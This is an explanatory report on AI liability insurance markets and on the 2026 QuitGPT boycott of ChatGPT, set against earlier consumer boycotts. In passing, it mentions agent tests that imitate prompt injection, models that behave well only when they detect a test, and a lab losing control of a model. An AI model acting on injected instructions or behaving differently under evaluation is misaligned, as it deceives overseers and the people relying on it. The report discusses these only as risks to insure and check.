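Insurers generally need state regulators' approval for such changes, and regulators have mostly given it. Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked to exclude AI losses from general liability policies, and regulators approved more than 80% of the requests, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*, which cites The Information. *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026*, from the insurance agents' trade association Big “I”, reports a broader analysis of filings up to April 21, 2026. Regulators had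 approved just over 41% of AI exclusions and refused less than 1%. The rest were presumably pending or withdrawn, so regulators had approved at least 97% of those they had ruled on. Regulators' reasons for refusing included overly broad wording and poor definitions of generative AI.

Insurers often file exclusions to keep them in reserve, so a regulator's approval doesn't mean that any policy contains them. AIG told the Illinois regulator that it had "no plans to implement" its exclusions immediately. In a Claims Journal article republished by Carrier Management, Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the ISO forms, said he didn't yet know how many insurers were adopting them. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports that most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI in September 2026. There appears to be no public count of policies that carry an AI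 exclusion. Insurers have a commercial reason not to add one, because a company that uses AI everywhere may switch to an insurer that still covers it.

Excluding AI from cover does little for safety by itself. It removes moral hazard because the company bears the loss, but careful companies lose the same cover as careless ones. The analysts behind the filing figures that Big “I” reported expect some insurers to exclude AI entirely and others to restore cover for AI use that a company discloses and an auditor can check. Restoring cover on those terms would give companies a reason to keep records of what their AI systems do.

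### Policies that set conditions

Insurers in London have moved further than those in America toward affirmative cover, which explicitly pays for AI losses. A similar change came earlier for cyber losses, such as those from hacking. From 2020, Lloyd's of London, a marketplace where many insurers share risks, made its members state whether each policy covered them. In 2025 some Lloyd's insurers began backing policies that pay when a company's AI tools make costly mistakes. The British trade association techUK has argued that safer AI systems should earn lower premiums, according to Tech Policy Press. The contrast with America is only partial, because Lloyd's insurers back firms that sell much of this cover to North American companies.

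| Product | What the insurer examines | What the policy pays for |
|---|---|---|
| AIUC's cover | The agent's results in tests under the AIUC-1 standard | Losses caused by a certified agent |
| Munich Re's aiSure | The model's accuracy and how stable it is | Compensation that a vendor owes when its model performs worse than guaranteed |
| Armilla | The model's performance before cover starts | Claims that arise when the model gets worse than that |
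| Testudo | How the company uses generative AI, alongside data on past lawsuits | Lawsuits against companies that use generative AI |

Armilla tests an AI system before insuring it and ties the cover to the result. If a chatbot answers correctly 95% of the time in the assessment but later only 85% of the time, the policy can pay for resulting claims. A chatbot that already performed badly in the assessment would not qualify, so the company would have to fix it before buying cover.

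The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) sets conditions most explicitly. Its co-founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurers can often make customers take certain steps to get certified. ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice agents, bought cover through AIUC after putting its agents through 5,835 tests in 14 risk categories. The tests imitated documented failures, such as invented answers and malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads. ElevenLabs also trains its own voice models, so the insurer's requirements reached a developer directly, though not one of the big labs.

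AIUC has a conflict of interest because it writes the standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. The agencies that rated mortgage bonds before the 2008 financial crisis had a similar conflict, because the companies whose bonds they rated paid them. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC itself. This risk gives it a reason to be strict about common failures, which would soon lead to claims. But a weak test for a very rare disaster could go unnoticed for years while AIUC collected its fees.

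The limits are also modest. AIUC has advertised cover of up to $50 million and Armilla up to $25 million, enough to cover the payroll company's $5 million mistake. EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026) notes that most of the new AI policies cover specific risks, many of which older policies may already have covered. GovAI's *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that limits could reach the billions by 2030, but only if the industry works together on incident data, standards and catastrophe models.

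### What the labs themselves can insure

Sources told the Financial Times that by October 2025 OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks. Another source said the figure was much lower, but all agreed that it fell far short of what the lawsuits against OpenAI might cost (Insurance Journal, 2025). Kevin Kalinich of Aon, the broker OpenAI used, said insurers broadly lacked the capacity to cover model developers. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims.

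Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026). The company also disclosed that some of its promises to cover others' legal claims have no cap, and that its directors' and officers' insurance was getting more expensive. EconoFact found it unclear how much of the settlement Anthropic was paying from its own funds.

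Anthropic had about 87 times the settlement on hand in October 2026, and a company that rich can refuse an insurer's conditions and bear the loss itself. Trout expects big labs to set up captives, which are subsidiaries that insure their own parent companies, as Google and Microsoft already have. A captive may be a sensible way to set money aside, but if its owner releases a model too soon, it is unlikely to refuse cover. Insurers have much more leverage over a start-up that can't win its first hospital contract without proof of insurance.

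Catastrophes are even harder to insure. A 0.01% yearly chance of a $100 billion loss is an expected loss of $10 million a year. A big lab could easily afford a premium of that size, but no insurer could pay the claim. To back the cover, investors would have to keep $100 billion available. If they wanted a return of 5% a year for putting that money at risk, the cover would cost $5 billion a year, 500 times the expected loss.

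An insurer might instead offer $1 billion of cover. Its expected loss would then be only $100,000 a year. A safeguard that halved the chance of disaster would save the insurer an average of $50,000 a year, which would hardly pay for one engineer to inspect the lab. The same safeguard would save society an average of $5 million a year.

Trout thinks insurers would study the danger, watch the lab closely and insist on safeguards, because one huge claim could ruin them and they can't rely on many small premiums to offset it. His best example is nuclear power. By the 1970s, with very little data, American insurers estimated that serious incidents would happen about once in 400 years of running a reactor, while a government report estimated once in 20,000. For 100 reactors, that means one every four years by the insurers' estimate and one every 200 years by the government's. The insurers' figure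 turned out to be roughly right. But nuclear plants also had a strong public regulator, and engineers understood reactor failures much better than anyone understands how a lab might lose control of a model.

### What happened with cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest test of these hopes, and researchers disagree about what it achieved. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that it largely failed to make companies more secure. Insurers relied on long questionnaires that missed important details, such as how a company had configured its encryption. They set most premiums by a company's revenue or industry, so better security often didn't lower the premium. An insurer that asked for a more thorough inspection risked losing the customer to a rival that didn't.

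Insurers also had trouble learning from attacks. Companies rarely had to report incidents other than breaches of personal data, and the lawyers insurers supplied sometimes discouraged investigators from recording which defences were in place, in case the record helped someone sue. A surge in ransomware, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment, caught insurers unprepared in 2019 and 2020, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. FDD (2026), a Washington research group, told the US Treasury in May that cyber insurance was not improving security behaviour.

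*Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI site, argues the opposite, that insurers' questionnaires and discounts have raised security across the industry. Trout accepts much of the criticism but says insurers have recently improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and agree on requiring controls such as multi-factor authentication, which makes users prove their identity in a second way when they log in. Trout works for AIUC, which would benefit from a larger insurance market, though he finished his research before he joined.

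The spread of multi-factor authentication is weaker evidence of insurers' influence than it looks, because regulators, software vendors and the attacks also gave companies reasons to adopt it. A better test would compare similar companies with and without insurance. Insurers probably helped most with controls they could easily check. For AI, they could check whether an agent needs human approval to move money, but it would be much harder to check whether a model behaves well only when it detects a test.

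Trout also argues that crude premiums can help. If insurers charge by size, a company that runs twice as many agents pays about twice as much and may decide to run fewer. But such premiums give the company no reason to choose a safer model.

### When many customers use the same model

Insurance works because most customers' losses happen at different times. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 2% yearly chance of a $5 million loss. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about 20 claims a year, or $100 million, and will almost never see more than 35. Now suppose all 1,000 companies use the same AI model, and each year there is a 2% chance that a fault in it causes every company a $5 million loss. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but when the fault occurs, the insurer owes $5 billion at once. An insurer that collected $140 million a year in premiums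 would need almost 36 years to collect that much.

Kalinich has said that insurers could survive a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company that used AI, but not a mistake by an AI developer that caused thousands of losses at once. An insurer can protect itself by capping its total payments for any one model or by covering companies that use different models. It could also refuse to cover more customers of a popular model, which would put pressure on the lab because its model was popular, however careful the lab had been.

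Insurers already face this problem in cyber risk, where a fault at one cloud provider can halt thousands of businesses. According to Trout, the 2024 CrowdStrike outage cost the world tens of billions of dollars. Schwarcz and Wolff say this danger has led cyber insurers to limit how much they cover and keep deductibles high, so that customers bear more of each loss.

### Public help and compulsory cover

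In *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, written for the think tank CSIS, Allen (2026) proposes four policy interventions to build a strong AI insurance market, which Allen hopes will speed up the adoption of AI. For someone worried about external risk, slower adoption may be the right result if insurers won't cover an AI agent because nobody can show that it is safe. Public help that made cover cheap without requiring better controls would then remove a useful obstacle.

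Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, proposes that the US government require insurers to price the most severe AI risks, as it has for years required them to price hypothetical terrorist attacks. An insurer might discover that it had unknowingly covered thousands of customers of the same model. But the exercise could backfire if, as Trout warns, insurers who become aware of catastrophic risk simply write new exclusions.

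Governments can also share the losses. After the September 11 attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, many limited terrorism cover or stopped selling it, and construction projects stalled because lenders required that cover. Congress then made insurers offer it again, with the government paying a large part of any loss above a deductible. FDD wants a similar program for cyber risk, with a cap on the government's liability and a way to recover taxpayers' money. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* recommends catastrophe bonds for losses too big for insurers. Investors earn a high yield on these bonds but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. Either arrangement makes a lab safer only if the lab pays more when it takes more risk.

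*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes that the government insure labs against losses nobody else can cover and charge each lab a compulsory fee based on its risk, as estimated by a survey of experts. In the example above, the fee would be $10 million a year, and a lab that halved its risk would save $5 million. But experts disagree enormously about such risks. If one expert put the yearly chance at 0.001% and another at 1%, the resulting fees would be $1 million and $1 billion, and lobbyists would have plenty of room to argue for the lower one.

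Trout would rather see the labs form a mutual, a nonprofit insurer that its customers own, and would make catastrophe cover compulsory only if that failed. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) describes a mutual that would enforce standards, review members' incidents and pay for shared safety research. If five labs split a $100 billion loss equally, each would owe $20 billion even if a rival caused it, so each would have a strong reason to check on the others. But the labs would also gain from easy standards and would be reluctant to show competitors their unreleased models. A lab that thought itself safer than the others might refuse to join unless the law required it.

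Compulsory cover also has drawbacks. According to *Negative Effects from Mandatory AI Liability Insurance*, a legal memo, labs may take less care once an insurer bears the loss, while claimants may sue more often and courts may award more because they know an insurer will pay. The memo argues that deductibles, risk-based prices and direct oversight can limit these effects but don't solve the problem of correlated losses. A mandate could also be much harder on a small developer than on Anthropic, and a $1 billion limit would leave 99% of a $100 billion loss uncovered.

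The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) objects to relying on insurance alone, because even compulsory insurance gives a lab little reason to be careful if courts won't hold it responsible. Insurers pay what their customers legally owe, so they have no reason to prevent harm that a lab can't be made to pay for. Trout would make labs liable for certain catastrophes even without proof of negligence. He points to American workplaces, where employers' liability for injuries became clear in the 1910s. Insurers then sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Those insurers had thousands of accidents to learn from each year.

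Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that more liability would have this effect on most AI risks, since insurers might spend the money on lawyers instead of safeguards. But they agree with Trout that governments should make AI companies report more about their risks and safeguards. Insurers need records of incidents, including which safeguards failed, to tell careful companies from careless ones. Schwarcz and Wolff argue that mandatory reporting of cyberattacks could have started twenty years earlier if regulators hadn't expected insurers to collect the data themselves.

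## What did the 2026 ChatGPT boycott achieve?

Governments, insurers and large companies can negotiate terms with a lab or its customers, but an individual subscriber can do little more than complain or cancel. In early 2026, the QuitGPT campaign asked ChatGPT users to cancel. The campaign estimated that it caused about 200,000 cancellations, less than 1% of OpenAI's subscribers. OpenAI amended its agreement with the Pentagon at the height of the protest, but its staff and the press were also pushing for this.

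### How the boycott began

QuitGPT started in early February over political donations. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna had each given $12.5 million in September 2025 to MAGA Inc., a fund that supports President Trump, according to Everything PR News' *Does ChatGPT Donate to Trump?* (2026). Together they supplied nearly a quarter of what the fund raised in the second half of that year. They gave another $25 million to Leading the Future, a group of political funds backing candidates who want national AI rules instead of separate state ones. OpenAI replied that it had given nothing to such funds and that employees' donations are personal.

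The organisers also objected that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that carries out deportations, used a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4. The tool screened job applicants' résumés, according to Financial News (2026), so it had no direct part in deciding whom to deport.

In mid-February QuitGPT promised to end the boycott if OpenAI's executives committed to stop all donations to Trump, Republicans and the AI industry's political fund. The campaign also complained on its website about advertising, environmental damage, emotional dependence and chatbots that reinforce delusions, but it made no demands about these. It recommended Claude, Gemini and several smaller services as replacements.

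A second campaign, Resist and Unsubscribe, had begun at about the same time. Scott Galloway, a marketing professor at New York University, started it after immigration agents shot and killed Alex Pretti, a nurse. Stoller (2026), in *Your spend as a ‘weapon’*, describes it as a temporary boycott of ten consumer technology companies, including OpenAI, and eight companies that Galloway accused of enabling ICE. The campaign recommended QuitGPT to supporters who wanted to take just one action. In March, Galloway made OpenAI the campaign's main target, according to his company, Prof G Media.

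OpenAI announced its agreement to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks hours after the government banned Anthropic. Demonstrators gathered outside OpenAI's headquarters on March 3, and QuitGPT added a demand that OpenAI refuse to let anyone use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons, the two uses over which Anthropic had lost its Pentagon work. The organisers set out both their demands in *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview with Psst.org, a nonprofit that helps tech workers disclose information. They said they would stop only when OpenAI had met the demands and someone had verified it.

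### What the campaign counted

QuitGPT's published total grew quickly, but it combined several kinds of action.

| Date in 2026 | Campaign's total | What it counted |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-February | 700,000 | Social media shares and sign-ups on its website |
| February 25 | 1.2 million | People who had "joined" |
| About March 2 | 1.5 million | Cancellations and shared messages, among other actions |
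| First week of March | 2.5 million | Cancellations, pledges to stop and shared news of the boycott |
| June | 4 million | Website signatures, social media shares and app usage data |

The February 25 figure comes from a comment on the forum post *Bregman makes a decent case for boycotting Chat GPT*. It shows that most of the 1.5 million reported in *'Cancel ChatGPT'* (Farrant, 2026) had joined before the Pentagon agreement existed. The agreement then helped the campaign add about a million more within days, reaching the 2.5 million reported in *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (FOX 13 News).

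Articles published months later still gave the total as 700,000 pledges, which is lower than other figures because it is the mid-February count. Everything PR News used it in a subheading in November, although the text below also gave the later figure of 2.5 million.

People can share a post without having a ChatGPT account, and someone who both signed the petition and shared it may have been counted twice. The June total, described in Tom's Guide's *A growing youth movement wants people to delete ChatGPT* (2026), also drew on app usage data, which could include people who deleted ChatGPT because they preferred Gemini or needed space on their phone.

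Journalists sometimes treated the totals as cancellations. The Business Standard's *Over 2.5m users boycott ChatGPT after OpenAI-Pentagon deal* reported that a tracking website had counted more than 2.5 million users who had already left. In the introduction to its interview with the organisers, Psst.org credited the campaign with over four million cancelled subscriptions. In the interview, the organisers said they had 4.5 million members and had directly caused just over 200,000 cancellations, less than one for every 20 members.

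The figure of 200,000 is plausible, though the organisers did not explain how they arrived at it and Psst.org did not verify it. On February 27 OpenAI had more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million consumer subscribers, so about one user in 18 was paying. If the same share of QuitGPT's 4.5 million members had paid, about 250,000 of them would have had a subscription to cancel. Members may have been more likely than other users to pay, but some never used ChatGPT, and others probably signed but kept their subscriptions.

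### Uninstalls and downloads

Outside estimates of app use are better evidence than the campaign's totals. The firm Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% on Saturday, February 28, compared with the day before. *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026) reports that these uninstalls averaged about three times their usual daily level over the four days to March 3. The organisers claimed an increase of almost 600%, about twice Sensor Tower's one-day figure.

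Sensor Tower did not publish the number of uninstalls behind these percentages. If 5,000 Americans normally delete the app each day, four days at triple the usual rate would mean 40,000 extra uninstalls. If 50,000 do, it would mean 400,000. Both numbers are small for an app with hundreds of millions of users. Deleting the app also doesn't cancel a subscription, and people can still use ChatGPT in a browser.

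Daily use fell much less than one might expect from the uninstall figures. ChatGPT's US daily users dropped 13% that Saturday and another 5% on Sunday, but Sunday's total was only 2% below the previous week's level. Most of the drop was probably the normal weekend lull, when fewer people work or study. Worldwide, ChatGPT's daily users rose 3% on Monday.

The reaction faded a good deal within two months but did not disappear. Uninstalls were 413% higher in March than a year earlier and 132% higher in April, according to The Verge's *ChatGPT downloads are slowing*, which also used Sensor Tower's data. Part of this increase came from the app's growth. ChatGPT had 78% more monthly users in April than a year earlier, so uninstalls per user were up by about 30%. In March, they were probably two to three times their level of a year earlier.

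### What the cancellations cost

A subscriber who pays $20 a month and leaves for a year costs OpenAI $240 in revenue. OpenAI was taking in about $2 billion a month at the end of March, or $24 billion a year, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI raises $122 billion, touts $2 billion in revenue a month*. By November its annualised revenue was about $50 billion. The table shows the loss under three assumptions about how many people cancelled.

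| Assumption | Subscribers lost | Yearly revenue lost | Share of $24 billion | Share of $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 1.5 million people in the early March count cancelled | 1.5 million | $360 million | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| The organisers' estimate is right | 200,000 | $48 million | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| The 1.5 million paid at the same rate as other users, and all who paid cancelled | 83,000 | $20 million | 0.08% | 0.04% |

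These sums are probably too high, because some subscribers paid for a cheaper plan and some will have returned within the year. OpenAI also saved the cost of serving those who left. At the 70% margin it reportedly earned on paying users in late 2025, losing 200,000 subscribers for a year would cost it about $34 million in profit.

In *The Algebra of Resistance*, Galloway (2026) calculated a much bigger effect by looking at OpenAI's value instead of its sales. Investors were about to value the company at about $850 billion, more than 40 times its yearly revenue of $20 billion. Galloway multiplied the $240 in lost yearly revenue by 40 and concluded that each cancellation takes about $10,000 off OpenAI's value. QuitGPT similarly claimed that its 200,000 cancellations had reduced OpenAI's market value by $1.5 billion, or $7,500 each.

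Galloway's multiple would be right only if investors cut their valuation in proportion to every lost dollar of revenue. They pay 40 times revenue because they expect fast growth, so a small loss that doesn't change their forecast may not affect the price at all. A visible slowdown could lower it by much more than 40 times the lost revenue. OpenAI's shares also weren't trading on a stock exchange, so there was no daily price to fall. A month after the Pentagon agreement, the company completed a $122 billion funding round, which suggests the boycott had not frightened investors much.

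Galloway's estimate for Resist and Unsubscribe has even weaker evidence behind it. The campaign's website had 1.5 million visits in its first three weeks. Galloway assumed that 5% of visits led someone to cancel subscriptions, typically two worth a total of $30 a month. That gives $27 million in lost yearly sales. Valuing each dollar of sales at $10 gives $270 million, close to the quarter of a billion dollars that the campaign claimed. Nobody checked how many visitors cancelled anything, and OpenAI was only one of the companies whose subscriptions they could choose to cancel.

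Galloway's other claims about the results were modest. Contacts at the target companies had told him that staff were discussing the campaign in product meetings and the cafeteria, but it had not yet reached their boards.

Cancellations by large customers could have cost OpenAI more than those by individual subscribers, with less organising. One QuitGPT supporter at the University of Edinburgh gathered 500 signatures asking the university to cancel its OpenAI contract, which the organisers said was worth more than $1 million a year. If the university had agreed, OpenAI would have lost as much revenue as if about 4,200 subscribers paying $20 a month had cancelled.

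### ChatGPT's growth after the boycott

The number of weekly ChatGPT users grew by about a third between February and November. *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (Hess, 2026) reports that OpenAI's count stayed a little above 900 million through March and April, then approached one billion by the end of July. *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (IT之家, 2026) reports that an OpenAI executive put the count at 1.2 billion on November 2, up 200 million in two months.

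The number of paying users also grew, passing 100 million by the start of December, according to ПРАЙМ's *Число платных подписчиков ChatGPT превысило 100 миллионов* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Consumer subscriptions had not necessarily doubled since February, because the newer figure includes accounts that businesses buy for their staff, as DoNews' *ChatGPT周活用户破12亿，付费用户超1亿* (2026) points out.

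If the boycott slowed ChatGPT's growth, it most likely did so during the slow spring. But OpenAI had originally aimed for a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, so growth was behind schedule before QuitGPT existed. Rivals were also gaining. The research firm Apptopia estimated that ChatGPT's share of US mobile users of AI apps fell from 69.1% in January 2025 to 45.3% in January 2026. QuitGPT's supporters cited this decline as proof that OpenAI was vulnerable. They may have been right, but the decline came before the boycott, so the boycott can't have caused it.

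Sensor Tower put ChatGPT's share of active users above 60% in April, according to Particle.news' *ChatGPT Growth Slows as Uninstalls Surge, Raising Pressure on OpenAI*. The two firms define the market differently, so comparing their figures doesn't show that ChatGPT had recovered its lost share.

OpenAI has not published cancellation figures, and its subscriber totals are too coarse to reveal 200,000 departures. If 5% of its 50 million subscribers cancel in a normal month, a boycott that added 200,000 cancellations over three months would raise the monthly number from 2.5 million by less than 3%. OpenAI could see much more, because it knows the hour of each cancellation and can ask subscribers why they left.

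A later appeal based on safety had no more visible effect on ChatGPT's total audience. In September the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called for a public boycott of all generative AI. He argued in *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) that the leading labs were knowingly doing something dangerous and irreversible without public consent, and had no serious plan for managing the risks. Some people may have quit over safety, but ChatGPT gained its 200 million extra weekly users at about that time.

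### Why OpenAI amended its agreement

Within days of the uninstall surge, OpenAI strengthened the limits on domestic surveillance in its agreement. Altman explained publicly that the company had rushed the deal, and the organisers say he also admitted at a staff meeting that he had handled it badly. The change and his comments are about equally consistent with pressure from users, staff or journalists.

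Lost revenue was probably not the deciding factor in OpenAI's agreement to the changes. People who cancel a monthly plan have usually paid to the end of the month, so the company had lost very little money by then. But managers would have seen the uninstalls and one-star reviews immediately, and the reviews were public, with more than 5,000 posted on March 2 alone. OpenAI was also raising $122 billion and had good reason to worry about how a sustained boycott would look to investors.

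Staff probably had more leverage per person than subscribers. If 20 researchers left, OpenAI might need months to replace them, and some of them would probably go to Anthropic. Losing 20 subscribers would cost it $4,800 a year. Anthropic's refusal also helped the critics by giving them a specific standard to hold OpenAI to and angry users another product to try.

The concession also cost OpenAI little revenue, because the Pentagon accepted the new surveillance language and OpenAI kept the contract. A boycott of this size would have been much less likely to make OpenAI abandon military work altogether.

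Even if users' anger did help, QuitGPT may not have organised it. A Reddit post urging people to cancel and delete ChatGPT received 30,000 upvotes, according to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026), while the campaign's Instagram account gained about 10,000 followers. A QuitGPT spokesperson told The New Arab (*AI, ethics, and global conflict*, 2026) that it was impossible to say exactly whether the movement had contributed to the rise in uninstalls. The movement may have helped most by preparing people in advance, since by late February more than a million had already heard that they could quit ChatGPT and where they could go instead.

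The campaign has made much less progress on its original demand. OpenAI still treats its executives' donations as personal, and Leading the Future remained active, spending money in 36 House and Senate races by September. By then, an affiliated group had also spent more than $8 million against Alex Bores, a New York candidate who lost. The amendment also left the demand on weapons largely unmet, because OpenAI's limits there still depended mostly on existing law and Pentagon policy.

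### How much of Claude's gain lasted?

Claude's US downloads rose 37% on February 27 and another 51% on February 28, doubling in two days. Its revenue from in-app subscriptions also rose, by 28% and then 25%. On February 28 Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store, and on March 2 it had more US downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

Claude had been climbing the chart for a month before that. It ranked 124th on January 28 and was in the twenties by February 22, two days before Hegseth gave Anthropic his ultimatum. Axios noted that several product launches had made Claude popular, particularly with businesses, and Anthropic had recently added a feature that let people import their memory from other chatbots. The dispute probably caused most of the final jump, which would have taken many more downloads than the earlier climb because apps at the top of the chart have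 far more downloads than those in the middle.

Claude kept attracting new users into the spring. In April its downloads were about 11 times higher than a year earlier, while ChatGPT's were up 14%. But at the time of the boycott ChatGPT's mobile audience was 60 times larger than Claude's, so Claude could have doubled its audience by winning fewer than 2% of ChatGPT's users. Even in June, only 7% of the users in Zou's survey had Claude as their main assistant.

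Many people who downloaded Claude probably kept ChatGPT too. Even before the boycott, one in five AI users had several AI apps, according to Apptopia data reported by Fortune (2026). Someone who tries Claude for a week out of sympathy and then returns to ChatGPT adds to Claude's downloads, but OpenAI loses almost nothing.

Prof G Media gave the dispute much more credit. It pointed out that Anthropic's annualised revenue had risen from $14 billion to $19 billion in a few weeks, and described the affair as a branding event that added $150 billion to the company's value. Consumers can't have accounted for much of that increase in revenue. At $20 a month, Anthropic would have needed about 21 million new subscribers to add $5 billion a year, and OpenAI had only about 50 million after selling subscriptions for three years. Most of the money must have come from businesses. Some may have admired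 Anthropic's stand, but they also had strong practical reasons to buy more, and many were using Claude to write code.

### Political switching in the other direction

Conservatives' main complaint about chatbots is that the chatbots favor liberal views. Elon Musk has promoted Grok as an alternative to models he considers "woke". President Trump attacked Anthropic as a "Radical Left AI company" on the day of the ban. His attack might have driven some of his supporters away from Claude, but not enough to keep it from reaching first place the next day.

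Grok grew, but it is unclear how much politics contributed. Ramp's payment records show more US businesses paying Grok's maker, but not why. Grok was also improving and was available to anyone on X. Sensor Tower's figures on the boycott and OpenAI's user counts aren't broken down by party, so they can't show whether Republicans were moving to Grok while Democrats moved to Claude. To find out, pollsters would need to ask the same people several times which assistant they use, how they vote and why they switched.

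A political boycott would have less effect if the company also gained or kept customers who share its politics. Suppose that 200,000 subscribers leave OpenAI because its president gave money to a Trump fund, while 150,000 others join, or stay when they would otherwise have left, because they approve of the donation. OpenAI's net loss is only 50,000 subscribers. A boycott demanding an end to mass surveillance of Americans might prompt less of this offsetting support, since voters in both parties have reason to dislike surveillance. QuitGPT combined that demand with one about donations to Republicans, which probably limited its appeal to conservatives.

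So far conservatives have put more pressure on AI labs through the government, as with Trump's order against "woke AI", than by cancelling their own subscriptions.

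## How long do consumer boycotts last, and whom should they target?

Many of the consumer boycotts that economists have measured faded within weeks, but sales of Bud Light beer are still falling more than three years after a boycott of the brand. The difference helps show what campaigns like QuitGPT might achieve, and whether people worried about AI should leave one lab or give up generative AI altogether.

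### Boycotts that faded

In early 2003 France opposed the US invasion of Iraq, and many Americans called for a boycott of French wine. Two teams of economists disagree about whether the boycott had any effect. Chavis and Leslie studied weekly sales in four cities and estimated that sales of French wine fell 13% over the six months after the war began. *French Wine and the U.S. Boycott of 2003* (Ashenfelter, Ciccarella and Shatz, 2007) found no effect in supermarket sales of nearly 4,700 wines.

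French wine's share of supermarket wine revenue fell from 3.11% in the 16 weeks before the boycott to 2.55% during it. But Americans always buy more French wine around Christmas and New Year, and its share had been declining for some time. After adjusting for both, Ashenfelter and colleagues found no remaining drop to attribute to the boycott. They point out that Chavis and Leslie's simpler estimates didn't account for the holidays, but they don't address another of the pair's estimates that did. The boycott could therefore still have had a modest effect.

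In 2020 the chief executive of Goya Foods, which sells mainly to Latino shoppers, praised President Trump. Critics called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters responded with a "buycott", buying more Goya products in support. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Tuchman, Liaukonyte and Zhu, 2022) compared purchases in Republican and Democratic counties. Most social media posts favored the boycott, but the people posting apparently did not make most of the purchases. Goya's sales rose 22% overall and 56.4% in heavily Republican counties, and the increase was gone within three weeks. In heavily Democratic counties a modest boycott effect lasted up to eight weeks, according to SciTechDaily, but Latino shoppers did not significantly reduce their purchases.

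Liaukonyte said in MPR News' *Bud Light sales dip after trans promotion* (2023) that other boycotts had followed a similar pattern, rising and fading within a single news cycle of two or three weeks.

### Bud Light and Tesla

The Bud Light boycott began in April 2023, when conservatives objected to a promotional post by the transgender influencer Dylan Mulvaney. In *Lessons from the Bud Light Boycott, One Year Later*, Liaukonyte, Tuchman and Zhu (2024) used purchase records from 150,000 households and found that sales over the next three months were 28% lower than in earlier years. By the last quarter of 2023, sales were down 32%. Republican counties cut back more at first, but the gap narrowed as shops gave Bud Light less shelf space, which reduced sales even to people who didn't object to the brand.

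Everything PR News' *Has Bud Light Recovered?* (2026) cites an estimate that Bud Light's US sales will be 19.6% lower in 2026 than in 2024. The boycott may not explain all of this later decline, because the brewer has been moving marketing money to Michelob Ultra, another of its beers.

Tesla's troubles are harder to date, because its chief executive, Elon Musk, angered customers several times, including by buying Twitter in 2022 and working for the Trump administration in 2025. In *The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales*, Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues (2025) used monthly registrations of new cars by county to compare how sales of Teslas and of other electric and hybrid cars changed in more and less Democratic counties after October 2022. They estimated that Tesla lost between 1 million and 1.26 million US sales by April 2025 because of Musk's politics, and that rivals gained almost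 as many.

Industry analysts doubted this estimate, according to Axios' *Musk's political foray cost Tesla huge sales, Yale study finds* (2025). Tesla's US sales peaked at about 671,000 a year, and the estimate implies that Tesla could have sold another 400,000 to 500,000 cars annually. Gillingham replied that Tesla could have produced the extra cars. The larger figure also depends on the assumption that, without Musk's politics, Democrats' and Republicans' preferences between Teslas and rival cars would have changed in the same way. If rivals released new models that appealed especially to Democrats, the method would wrongly attribute some of those models' sales to Musk's politics.

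Musk endorsed Germany's far-right AfD party in December 2024. IZA's *The cost of taking sides* (2026) reports that Tesla sold at least 6,500 fewer cars in Germany than expected in the first half of 2025. Sales held up better in districts where the AfD was strong, but not by enough to make up for the loss elsewhere.

Tesla's European customers have since returned in large numbers. Its registrations there fell 27% in 2025 (Reuters, *Tesla registrations in Europe show little recovery in January*, 2026). In March 2026 French registrations tripled from a year earlier to 9,569, almost a monthly record, and *Tesla makes a comeback in European sales charts* (newmobility.news, 2026) mentions a cheaper Model Y as a possible reason. Semafor (2026) attributes the European recovery to high fuel prices after the war in Iran, which outweighed people's dislike of Musk. By September European registrations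 were up 72.5% on a year earlier (Morningstar, *Tesla Logs Surge in European Monthly Sales*, 2026), though Musk had not apologised or changed his politics. A much better model could bring people back to ChatGPT in the same way.

### The cottage cheese boycott

A boycott can also end quickly because it succeeds. In June 2011 Israelis organised on Facebook to demand that the price of a tub of cottage cheese fall from about 7 shekels to 5. More than 105,000 people joined within about two weeks. Hendel, Lach and Spiegel (2017) studied the effect in *Consumers' activism*, using daily sales data from all Israeli supermarkets and most grocery stores.

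The average price of cottage cheese fell 24% almost overnight. Because of the lower price, the quantity sold dipped only slightly in the first week and then rose, according to the World Economic Forum's *Cottage cheese and the economics of social media protests* (2015). Hendel and colleagues therefore estimated how much people would normally have bought at the new price, and found that sales at the start would have been 30% higher without the boycott. Sales returned to normal after about six weeks, but the price was still low six years later.

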